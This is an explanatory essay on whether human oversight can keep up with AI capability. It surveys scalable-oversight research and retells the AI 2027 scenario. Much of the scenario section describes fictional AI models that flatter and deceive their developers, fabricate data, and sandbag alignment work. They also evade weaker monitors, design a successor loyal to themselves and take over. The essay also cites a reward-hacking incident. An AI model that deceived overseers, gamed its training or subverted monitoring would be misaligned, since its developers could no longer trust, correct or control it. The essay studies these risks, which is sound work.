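# Whether Human Oversight of AI Can Keep Pace with AI Capability, and What AI 2027 Adds to the Argument

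## The argument that oversight will fall behind

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is people's ability to see what an AI system does, judge whether it is acceptable, and stop or correct it. The European Union's AI Act requires oversight for high-risk systems, and many AI products ask users for approval before taking certain steps. For about a decade, researchers have worried that this ability will weaken as AI systems improve, because the systems will produce more work, more quickly, and fewer people will be able to understand it. The scenario *AI 2027*, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, turned this worry into a widely read story, but the argument does not depend on the scenario.

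### What oversight consists of

Oversight involves seeing, judging and correcting what a system does, and a person may be able to do some of these but not others. An engineer may read a complete log of a system's actions and still be unable to tell whether a change was sound, and a customer may know at once that a payment was wrong but have no way to reverse it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, similarly define oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override automated behaviour. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, define it as understanding a process and exercising informed control over it. Neither definition covers a person who merely signs things off. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a signature means little unless the person giving it has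 good evidence, enough time to weigh it, and the power to step in and change what happens.

AI models are harder to oversee than ordinary software because nobody writes their behaviour line by line. Developers start with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and adjust the numbers until the network predicts text well. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the numbers are adjusted to make whatever scored highly more likely. The scores may come from human raters, other AI models or automatic tests, such as whether a program runs. Nobody can yet tell how a model will behave by reading its code and numbers, so people have to judge it largely by what it does. If tired reviewers approve fluent but wrong answers, and developers train on those approvals, the next model will produce more wrong answers. Mitchell and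 colleagues describe this feedback loop as a risk for today's products.

An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. It breaks a goal into smaller tasks, acts, observes the result and revises its plan until it finishes or reaches a stopping point. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines agentic systems partly by the fact that humans check them far less often than the systems act. An error can therefore affect many steps before anyone checks.

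### The premises

Stated as a chain of reasoning, the argument runs as follows.

1. The capability of AI systems grows quickly.
2. Human attention and understanding do not.
3. AI helpers can close the gap only if people can trust them.
4. Companies will not wait for oversight to catch up.
5. So people will end up approving work they cannot judge.

The usual evidence for rapid growth comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities that matter for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable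 Tasks* (2026) reports that the time horizon doubled every four months on METR's original chart. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time matters more for the argument about oversight, because that argument is about rates.

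It is much less certain that ordinary work follows the same curve. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that at an 80% success rate, task lengths estimated from METR's measure were 33 and 41 times as long as those implied by internal data from OpenAI and Google. Progress is also uneven. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. This weakens the argument somewhat, because capability seems to be growing fastest where checking is easiest. However, AI may also be speeding up its own development. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's investigation of the AI company Anthropic that AI has probably already doubled the pace of progress there, compared with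 the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.

Human attention is limited. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) points to decades of research on automation in which people fall back on mental shortcuts, and in which explanations from the system do not guarantee that they understand it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI also makes people worse at overseeing it. They build on an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less ready the operator is when the machine fails. Users who face a stream of approval requests also stop reading them closely. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, developers who learned a new programming library with AI help came away worse at understanding, reading and debugging code (cited in Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield,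 *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, 2026).

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions for the user to authorise. Part of their evidence is self-reports and a study of essay writing, so the size of the effect on professional reviewers is still unknown. Whatever its size, the argument that oversight will fall behind requires only that unaided human capacity does not double every few months.

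Oversight then depends much more on the AI helpers. An AI that watches other AIs may share their faults, and spotting a problem does not by itself prevent it, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its models lack the ability to scheme against their developers. One of its counter-arguments is that if AI systems help write the monitors and logging tools later used to oversee AI, a misaligned system (one pursuing goals other than those its developers intended) could attack those tools too. According to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute wrote in November 2026 that no reliable evidence shows current safety techniques can ensure the safety of more capable systems. AI workers are easier to oversee in some ways, however.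 They leave extensive logs, as Chan and colleagues point out, and a company can watch them continuously, which human employees would not accept.

The premise that companies will not wait rests on incentives. Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury (2026) argue in *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* that competition pushes AI into use faster than people can control it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that oversight is also expensive and can undermine an agent's main selling point, which is that it works alone. A company might therefore be able to check its systems and choose not to. Of the four premises, this is the most open to change, because it describes a decision that laws or agreements can alter.

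### Four ways to fall behind

Oversight can fail through volume, speed, comprehension or legibility, and each calls for a different remedy.

When AI produces too much output, nobody looks at most of it, even if each item would be easy to assess. Bodkin and colleagues think the quantity of AI-written code and experiments threatens to overwhelm reviewers long before the work becomes too difficult for experts to understand. Part of the remedy is to review fewer items and choose them better. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sensibly points out that people need not inspect every action if automatic checks and limited permissions ensure that the important decisions still reach them.

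An AI agent's speed mainly makes it harder for people to correct its actions. A reviewer may see an action and judge it rightly, but too late to intervene. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that emergency off-switches and rollbacks may not work against agents that act at superhuman speed. Requiring permission before irreversible actions would restore the time to intervene, but would slow the agent down.

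A reviewer who has the work and enough time to check it may still not understand it well enough to tell whether it is right. Research by AI might rest on unfamiliar mathematics, for instance, or contain errors that people rarely make and so do not look for. The difficulty is greatest for tasks that are easy to do but hard to verify, according to research that *Law at the Speed of AI* cites. Adding reviewers with the same knowledge would not help much.

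Legibility is how well an overseer can read the reasoning behind a model's work. Many current models write out a chain of thought, the text in which they work through a problem before answering, and an overseer can check it for signs of bad intent. If the text does not reflect what drove the model's actions, or if the model reasons in a form that people cannot read, the overseer sees only the behaviour. That behaviour is also harder to judge without the reasoning, because an honest mistake and a deliberate one can look the same from outside.

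### How much a team can check

The share of AI work that people can check depends on how quickly their review tools improve. Suppose a team today checks everything its AI agents produce, and the agents' output doubles every six months. After two years, output is sixteen times its starting level, so a team with the same review capacity can check only one sixteenth of it. The team can still check everything if better tools have also doubled its review capacity every six months.

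If output doubles every *w* months and the capacity to check it doubles every *c* months, the share checked after *t* months is 2 to the power (*t*/*c* − *t*/*w*), capped at one. The figures below are illustrative and assume that output doubles every six months.

| Time passed | Capacity fixed | Capacity doubles every 12 months | Capacity doubles every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | all | all | all |
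| 1 year | 1/4 | 1/2 | all |
| 2 years | 1/16 | 1/4 | all |
| 3 years | 1/64 | 1/8 | all |

The middle column shows that even tools that improve quickly only postpone the problem if output grows faster still. The dispute over oversight is largely about how fast output will grow, and there is little evidence to settle it. Chan and colleagues describe the problem as an oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight a process needs and how much it gets. They found little data even on how often human reviewers miss errors introduced by AI.

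The share of work checked can also be a misleading measure of oversight. A team needs only a reasonable sample to discover a common fault. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of items are faulty, 17 random checks will find at least one fault with 99% probability; if one in twenty is faulty, it takes 90. Those numbers hold whether the agents produced a thousand items or a million. But the chance that random checks catch a single disastrous action equals the share of work checked, so a team that reviews one sixteenth of the work will miss it fifteen times out of sixteen.

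The argument has three main replies. Checking work can be easier than doing it, as when a program confirms each step of a mathematical proof, so a reviewer need not match the author's ability. Tools for checking also improve, often because of the same advances that create the extra work. And people can slow development if oversight lags. Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools are necessary but doubt that they will be enough, since explanations can be wrong and reading them takes attention, which long use of AI erodes.

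### The term "scalable oversight"

Researchers call the technical side of the problem scalable oversight. It means finding methods that let people, or weaker AIs, supervise AIs that are better than they are at the task. The term originally referred to a more modest problem, in which people are able to judge the work but don't have time to check all of it. It goes back to *Concrete problems in AI safety* (Amodei et al., 2016), though the phrase in the abstract is "scalable supervision". The paper's example is an office-cleaning robot. Ideally, the robot's score would depend on how satisfied the user would be after hours of careful inspection, but nobody can inspect the office for hours after every training attempt. Developers would have to use quicker signals, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot that hides the mess could score well.

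The early proposals date from 2018, and later work still draws on them. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides and a person decides which is right. Iterated amplification splits a hard task into parts that people can supervise. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) addressed how to create agents that follow their users' intentions, and helped start a line of work in which one model helps people find flaws in another's output.

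By 2022 the emphasis had moved from the reviewer's time to the reviewer's ability. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. It also tried out a way to study the problem, called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task at which a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers using the model but no expert help, and the experts then mark the results. In the first, simplified trial, answer keys stood in for the experts. Participants answered either specialised exam questions or questions about a story of some 5,000 words, with only five minutes for the story questions. With an unreliable chat assistant, they beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points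 and their own unaided scores by up to 36. The results cover only eight people, four on each task, because the researchers excluded one participant per task who outscored the model without help. Even so, the trial suggests that an assistant can be useful before it is fully trustworthy, though it did not test one that was trying to deceive.

The wider meaning drew criticism. *Safetywashing* (2024) presented arguments on both sides, including the complaint that scalable oversight had become so broad that it could mean any work on getting superhuman AI to do what people want. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes experiments from 2024 in which weaker models judged stronger ones. The experiments found that the approach works in some conditions but fails when the difference in ability grows too large. In 2026 Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI company using these methods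 in production. They also knew of no research on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output, a problem close to the one the cleaning robot illustrated ten years earlier.

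## How humans lose track of the AIs in AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* follows OpenBrain, a fictional American AI company, from mid-2025 to the point where its systems surpass people at every mental task. Much of the story is about jobs, spying and rivalry with China, but it also describes how oversight weakens over four successive models, Agent-1 to Agent-4. Each model does more of the company's research than the one before, and the staff understand less of what it does.

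### Who wrote the scenario, and how

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the work on AI 2027 with Eli Lifland, a highly ranked forecaster, and Thomas Larsen, an AI safety researcher. Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, forecast computing power and security, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them livelier. Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that he wrote the first draft in early 2024, more than a year before publication.

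The team wrote one period of the story at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded it and started again. They took feedback from over 100 people and ran about 25 tabletop exercises, which are group simulations of how events might unfold. According to the AI Futures Project, participants have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. The exercise starts in April 2027, just after an American company has built an AI that codes better than the best humans and China has stolen a copy. Because the exercise takes these events as given, it can suggest how people would react to them but not how likely they are.

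The group says its goal is predictive accuracy. Lifland explained that the team chose what it thought most likely for the main developments, such as misalignment and government involvement, then filled in details it knew were individually improbable. The date is also less firm than the title suggests. The team thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AI to match people in all areas, but in *AI 2027*'s footnotes, Kokotajlo and Lifland put the team's median estimates between 2028 and 2035.

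### Agent-1 and Agent-2

In late 2025, OpenBrain trains Agent-1 to memorise and reason about the Spec, a document that sets out the goals and rules the model should follow. The company cannot check whether the training worked. A model that gives honest answers might be committed to honesty, or it might be honest only as a means to some other end, or only about things the company can check. All of these would look the same in testing. To tell them apart, the company would need much better interpretability, the research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Instead, its researchers look for cases where Agent-1 departs from the Spec. They find that it often tells them what they want to hear, and that in a few staged tests it hides evidence that it failed a task.

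This ignorance does little harm at first, because Agent-1 is bad at long tasks and works best under close management. But Agent-1 already speeds up OpenBrain's research. AI 2027 measures the speedup with the AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster a company improves its AI algorithms with AI help than without it. In early 2026 the multiplier is 1.5, so OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI help.

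The multiplier covers the whole research process, including the time experiments take to run. It leaves out the gains from adding computing power, which account for about half of AI progress. It measures speed relative to human researchers working alone. If they would halve the cost of training a certain kind of model every year, then with a multiplier of 100, the cost would halve every 3.65 days, but diminishing returns would also set in 100 times sooner.

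By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, and the multiplier is 3. Agent-2 never finishes training, because OpenBrain updates it every day on data that the previous day's version produced. This makes it harder to oversee than AI 2027 spells out, since any test that takes longer than a day describes a version OpenBrain has already replaced. The safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped, but the team cannot tell from its tests whether Agent-2 would try.

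OpenBrain responds by keeping the model to itself. That limits misuse, but it also leaves fewer people able to notice a problem. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's account, only 200 of the company's researchers and 50 government officials have full knowledge. Ten of those researchers work on alignment, the effort to make models pursue the goals their developers intend. In February, Chinese spies steal Agent-2, and OpenBrain's main rival, a Chinese company called DeepCent, stays close behind from then on.

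### Agent-3 and neuralese

Agent-3 arrives in March 2027, after thousands of copies of Agent-2 have helped find better algorithms. One breakthrough changes how the model thinks. An ordinary language model reasons at length by writing text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and reading it back. Results from its later stages of calculation can return to the earlier stages only through these tokens, which carry very little information. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 holds log₂(100,000), or about 16.6, bits. The model's internal state at each step consists of several thousand numbers, each of which holds about as much information as a token.

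AI 2027 uses the word "neuralese" for reasoning that a model does in vectors, or lists of numbers, instead of text. The model passes these vectors straight back to its own early layers, which lets it carry forward over 1,000 times as much information at each step as text would allow. Agent-3's long-term memory is also stored as vectors.

In AI 2027, people cannot read the vectors Agent-3 reasons in. Researchers who could once follow a model's chain of thought now have to ask Agent-3 to translate and summarise its own reasoning, or study the vectors with limited interpretability tools. The first option relies on the honesty of the system they are trying to check.

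When AI 2027 came out, its authors knew of no leading company that had put neuralese into its best models. They guessed that the performance gain was still too small to justify the extra training cost. Training with neuralese costs more because the model has to predict the words of a sentence one by one, whereas a model learning from ordinary text can predict them all at once. The authors expected this trade-off to look much better by April 2027. If it did not, they thought something else might have a similar effect. For example, models might learn to think in an efficient artificial language, or companies might train the written reasoning to look nice, so that it stopped being a reliable guide to the model's thinking.

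AI 2027 also concedes that the first AIs to automate AI research might still think in mostly faithful English. Misalignment would then be much easier to notice, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". A large part of the plot therefore depends on a design choice that companies could make differently. However, readable text is not enough by itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in 2026 that monitoring chains of thought was becoming less effective (Fortune, 2026).

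### The workload

Agent-3 is the scenario's first superhuman coder, an AI that does any coding task the best engineer at an AI company does, but faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain uses 6% of its computing power to run 200,000 copies. On average, it takes about four copies to do the job of one top coder, so OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 top coders, each working at 30 times human speed. Together they do the work of 1.5 million top human coders. AI 2027 describes OpenBrain in early 2026 as a company of roughly 3,000 people. If it is still about that size, each employee would have to keep track of the work of 500 coders, or each of the ten alignment researchers the work of 150,000.

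These ratios make the overseers' task look somewhat worse than it is, because progress grows much less than labour does. All that extra coding raises the progress multiplier only to 4. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, supposes that a superhuman coder makes the coding part of research about 100 times faster, but estimates that research as a whole would go only about five times faster. Experiments still take time to run, and somebody has to decide which ones are worth running and what the results mean. A manager who only needs to follow the main findings therefore has a few times more to read than before. Somebody looking for a deliberate flaw hidden in the code has a much bigger problem, because the flaw could be anywhere in the work of those 1.5 million coders.

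In AI 2027, people need several days to double-check what Agent-3 does in one. If "several" means three, a team that checked everything would have 60 days of checking left after the first 30 days. OpenBrain instead has Agent-2 and other weaker models read Agent-3's output, while people look at a small fraction of it. This keeps the reviewers' workload manageable, but it leaves most of the supervision to models less capable than Agent-3.

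The safety team has other methods too:

- They put the same problem to Agent-3 twice, wiping its memory in between, and look for discrepancies.
- They stage situations in which the model seems to have a chance to misbehave unobserved.
- They use probes, which are detectors trained to recognise patterns in a model's internal activity that go with bad behaviour.
- They build deliberately misaligned models to find out whether their training methods would correct them. The worst cases stay misaligned.

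In AI 2027, researchers can't be sure that Agent-3 is trustworthy. Before its honesty training, it sometimes fabricates data. The fabrications become rarer as the training goes on, which could mean that Agent-3 has become more honest or better at lying. It passes honesty tests on well-defined machine learning tasks, where researchers can tell true answers from false ones and train accordingly, but it still tells people what they want to hear on questions whose answers can't be checked.

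Some evidence for this part of the story already existed in 2025. AI 2027 cites an OpenAI training run in which models cheated the grading system to get higher scores. OpenAI's researchers caught the cheating partly because the models had written "let's hack" in their chain of thought. The example supports the worry about training and shows how much an overseer would lose if models reasoned in neuralese instead of text.

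By June 2027 in AI 2027, AIs have multiplied the pace of OpenBrain's research by 10, and most of its staff can no longer contribute usefully. The best researchers work increasingly long hours and wake each morning to another week's worth of progress. When they suggest an experiment, the AIs often reply that they tried it three weeks ago. Research would still slow by half without people, but they spend most of their time trying to keep up with what the AIs have produced.

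### Agent-4 outgrows its supervisor

In AI 2027, OpenBrain completes Agent-4 in September 2027. Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of it at about 50 times human thinking speed. Algorithmic progress becomes 50 times faster than human researchers could achieve alone. Agent-3 has to supervise Agent-4 but understands it no better than people understand Agent-3. Agent-3 cannot read Agent-4's neuralese, the internal vectors it reasons in, and Agent-4 can predict exactly what will look good to Agent-3.

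OpenBrain also has copies of Agent-4 watch one another, but this fails too. Kokotajlo and Lifland allow that a more careful arrangement might have solved the problem of who watches the watchers. Part of the difficulty is that Agent-3 monitors can read every line of code Agent-4 writes, but following its internal computation takes much more computing power. If a company uses 1% of its computing power for monitoring, and the monitor needs a tenth as much as Agent-4 to run, the monitor can cover only a tenth of Agent-4's computation.

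Agent-4 is misaligned, as Agent-3 was. Agent-4's training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks. A small part aimed at honesty, but outside a narrow range of checkable questions, the training process could not distinguish honest claims from claims that only seemed honest. Unlike Agent-3, which wanted to look good, Agent-4 works against OpenBrain. It does most of its assigned tasks properly but holds back on research that might expose it. It also plans to design its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals instead of the Spec. OpenBrain will keep giving Agent-4 more responsibility as long as it appears trustworthy, so it does not need to escape.

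The multiplier also makes any pause for safety testing look more expensive. The last column below follows directly from the scenario's figures.

| Date in the scenario | Newest model | Multiplier | Time needed for a year's worth of unaided progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | 8 months |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | 4 months |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | 3 months |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 | 5 weeks |
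| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | 1 week |

If OpenBrain stopped for two months of testing at a multiplier of 50, it would lose about eight years of progress at the unaided human rate. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because AI 2027 predicts that Agent-4's research will soon run up against the limits of its own design. But a company that believed the simple calculation would be very reluctant to stop.

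### Why the warning signs are not enough

The company does notice that something is wrong. When Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, they do better on some alignment tasks, as though Agent-4 had been using part of its ability to do them badly. The probes also suggest that Agent-4 is thinking about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated work. Experiments on the deliberately misaligned models show that OpenBrain's methods could not reliably detect or remove this kind of scheming if it existed.

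OpenBrain cannot judge with confidence what the evidence means, because each finding has an innocent explanation. Probes raise false alarms, Agent-4 has to think about deception when it does alignment research, and AI systems often respond oddly to small changes. The experiments on misaligned models show only that Agent-4 could be scheming undetected.

Correcting the problem would also be disruptive, because Agent-4 runs much of the company's daily operations, including its cybersecurity. The safety team wants to shelve it and have Agent-3 help design a more transparent system, even if the new one is less capable. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. A whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*, and after a public outcry the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company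 leaders. The chief executive proposes more safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at nearly full speed.

OpenBrain is arguably lucky to have any warning. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought it very plausible that nobody would catch a system like Agent-4. They also said a real company could put significantly more or less effort into looking than OpenBrain does in their story.

### The race ending

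The scenario splits at the committee's vote. In the version the team wrote first and considered more likely, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes and the warning signs disappear. This reassures its leaders, but the signs have disappeared only because Agent-4 has become more careful.

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, Agent-4 then builds Agent-5, which is loyal to Agent-4. The company keeps its monitoring system, but the system no longer works. Agent-2 and Agent-3 are obsolete, and Agent-4 is on Agent-5's side. Agent-2 does most of the monitoring because it seems wasteful to spend more on running a less capable model than on running Agent-5 itself. Agent-5 has also designed much of the system that is supposed to monitor it. People can still read all of its code, but they can't understand it.

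From then on, Agent-5 makes sure the committee sees only evidence that encourages trust. By mid-2028 it still needs permission for high-level decisions, but the authorities almost always grant it. The American and Chinese AIs later negotiate a peace treaty that secretly serves their own goals. In 2030 their joint successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. AI 2027 places the last plausible chance for people to keep control in December 2027, at a time of general optimism.

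### The slowdown ending

In the other branch the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, so two members changing their votes would lead to the other ending. OpenBrain first cuts off the memory that Agent-4's copies share, so they have to message each other in English, which weaker models can read. The company also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, giving it five times the expertise it had before. The researchers isolate versions of Agent-4 saved in different weeks and ask each one the same detailed questions about its past research. The answers contradict one another, exposing lies that give the company enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down.

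This episode is more encouraging about human oversight than the rest of the plot. The researchers are less capable than Agent-4 and cannot reproduce its work, but they can catch it in a contradiction. Their success depends on having enough experts, enough time and a way to stop the copies from coordinating.

OpenBrain then gives up neuralese. Its next model, Safer-1, reasons in English, and the company avoids training the reasoning to look nice. Safer-1 has a multiplier of only 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. It is still misaligned, because its training was much the same, but people can generally follow its reasoning and would quickly notice any substantial plotting. The recovery still depends partly on Agent-4, which the company had reason to distrust. Kokotajlo and Lifland add in a footnote that the team used Agent-4's help to train Safer-1, since people working alone could hardly have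 kept up.

The plan after that, as the AI Futures Project sets it out, has five steps:

1. Use Safer-1 as a researcher, and rely on its readable reasoning to keep it under control.
2. Try different ways of training it, and read its reasoning to find out which parts of the Spec took hold.
3. Train Safer-2 with the same readable design and a method that instils the intended goals.
4. Build Safer-3, a much more capable model whose reasoning people cannot read but Safer-2 can.
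5. Repeat the last step, so that each model oversees the next.

The second step gives OpenBrain the check it lacked with Agent-1. In the fourth step, humans again give up direct oversight, but the company has better reason to trust the supervisor that replaces them. Such a chain works only if each model can reliably judge its successor, which is probably easier when successive models differ only slightly.

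In the story, keeping its AIs' reasoning readable delays OpenBrain by about three months. Safer-2, ready in January 2028, performs roughly as well as Agent-4 did the previous October. Even that delay is long enough for DeepCent to catch up. OpenBrain regains its lead because the President closes the AI projects of five other American companies and sells it most of their computing power. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world total from 20% to 50%.

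By April 2028 humans have lost track of the AIs again. Almost half a million AI researchers are working on Safer-4 at 40 times human speed, and the human alignment team cannot follow their work. AIs also wrote most of the tests and most of the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough to use. Some of the team beg for more time, but OpenBrain goes ahead because DeepCent is close behind, and Safer-4 turns out to be aligned.

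Human oversight therefore lapses in both endings. In the better one, the slowdown ending, people could read a model's thoughts for a few months before oversight lapsed, and they used that time well, but they were also lucky. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that this ending "makes optimistic technical alignment assumptions" and does not recommend it as a plan. Lifland told AXRP that the team tried to write a version with a longer and safer slowdown, but could not make the international politics believable. The team returned to the problem in a later scenario, *AI 2040*, which does recommend a plan. In it, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence (AI much better than the best people at every mental task) until 2040.

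### What the failure of oversight assumes

The oversight failure in the race ending rests on at least six assumptions:

1. AI makes AI research dozens of times faster within about two years.
2. The most capable models stop reasoning in text that people can read.
3. Training gives the models goals that their developers did not intend, and testing cannot rule this out.
4. Weaker AIs cannot reliably supervise stronger ones with the staff and computing power that the company provides.
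5. A rival is so close that a delay of a few months seems unacceptable.
6. Leaders keep using a suspect system unless the evidence against it is conclusive.

The speed of AI progress in the scenario is very uncertain. Kokotajlo and Lifland say that their forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment. If a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, their median date for superintelligence would be April 2028, but their 80% range runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100. The team has since lowered its estimate of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated (AI Futures Project, *AI Futures Model*, 2025). A smaller speed-up would leave more time to test each model before the next one arrived. But the volume of work would still be a problem, since Agent-3 already produces more than people can check when AI speeds up research only fourfold.

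The assumption that the AIs would be misaligned has less support than the scenario's level of detail might suggest. The team built numerical models for computing power and the pace of research but had nothing comparable for alignment. Lifland told AXRP that the decision to make the AIs misaligned probably came from the team's median view going in and the difficulty of changing one's mind. He said he was generally confused about the chances of alignment going well. Still, people can lose track of AIs whose goals are good, as they do with Safer-4. Misalignment makes the loss disastrous, and without oversight people would have trouble telling whether the AIs were misaligned.

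The close rival matters because it makes every delay look dangerous. Lifland said the team gave OpenBrain a clear lead over other American companies mainly because OpenAI seemed to be ahead in early 2024, and that he now expects a closer contest. That could help oversight by giving companies less time to keep a powerful model secret, so outsiders would see its abilities sooner. But the companies might trust each other less, and OpenBrain would be racing its American competitors as well as DeepCent.

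## How the AI 2027 forecast has held up

*AI 2027* puts a date on most of its events, so readers can now compare its first year and a half with what happened. Its authors have also revised their forecasts several times. At the end of 2025 they moved their dates later, and by November 2026 they had returned them to 2027.

### The two models behind the dates

The scenario's timetable is based on two numerical models. The timelines model estimated when a superhuman coder would arrive, and the takeoff model estimated how long it would then take to reach superintelligence.

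The timelines model extrapolated METR's time horizon, which Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project has called the best available benchmark for this purpose. The forecaster guesses what horizon a superhuman coder would need and counts the doublings between that and today's. If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, the wait is

doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ current horizon).

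For example, going from 1 hour to 1,024 hours takes ten doublings, or 40 months if each doubling takes four months. The model also gave a lot of weight to a faster, "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. One argument for this curve is that someone who can run a two-year project needs few new skills to run a four-year one.

The takeoff model split the path from a superhuman coder to superintelligence into stages. For each stage, the team guessed how long human researchers would need without AI help and divided that time by the AI R&D progress multiplier, which rises along the way. Nobody has observed a takeoff, so the team could not check its guesses against past cases.

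The AI 2027 forecasters' medians for AI that matches people in all areas ran from 2028 to 2035, later than the year in the title, because their forecasts had long tails. If AI did not reach that level soon, an unexpected obstacle might delay it for decades. Suppose a forecaster gives such AI a 6% chance of arriving before 2027, 15% in 2027, 12% in 2028, 9% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, and spreads the other 50% thinly over later years. The most likely single year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2030, and the forecaster thinks there is an 85% chance that such AI will not arrive in 2027.

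Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030, later than the model's December 2028, because he expected the model to have flaws he had not found. In August 2026 he thought 2030 looked closer to the truth. The press often missed these distinctions. In January 2026 the team published a correction explaining that it had never been confident of human-level AI in 2027. Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027* summarises the correction.

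### The criticism of the timelines model

The most detailed criticism is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, June 2025), by a pseudonymous computational physicist. titotal examined the models' code, which is only about 300 lines long, and objected most to the superexponential curve. *The practical value of flawed models*, a largely sympathetic response, also called the curve unjustified. Its author had already set the chance of superexponential growth to roughly zero when trying out the code.

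A forecaster who assumes the accelerating curve has settled much of the answer before looking at how capable today's models are. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. The doublings then take 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … months. This total never exceeds 40, however many terms are added, so the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. The starting point hardly affects the result. On this curve, AI with a 15-minute horizon reaches 2,000 hours, about one working year, in 30 months, and AI with a one-minute horizon gets there only three months later. With steady four-month doublings, the gap would be almost 16 months.

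Critics also disagreed about how closely a forecasting model should fit the past. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomed the scrutiny but found that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with historical data. A rough fit is tolerable when a forecast extends a trend by a year or two, but harder to excuse when, as here, the shape of the curve largely determines the result.

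Lifland had checked the critique for errors before it was published, and he released an updated model on 8 June. Titotal said the update addressed some of the objections but that most still stood. The AI 2027 team defended publishing even a flawed model, because readers can then see where the dates come from and others can improve it. This is a good argument for publishing the model but a weaker one for relying on its dates. Titotal objected most to people making life decisions based on the model.

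### How the dates moved

The team released its replacement model, the AI Futures Model, on 31 December 2025. Its forecast for full coding automation was three to five years later than the old model's. The team also adopted a slightly easier milestone, the automated coder, which arrives when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median for this milestone was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032.

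Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasts about halfway back, bringing Kokotajlo's median forward to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030. New models had kept up the faster trend in time horizons, and both men shortened their estimates of the doubling time, Kokotajlo from 5.5 months to 4. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one. Nobody can measure this threshold, so a forecast that depends on it can change substantially because of one person's impression of a new model. Kokotajlo's cut alone removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate.

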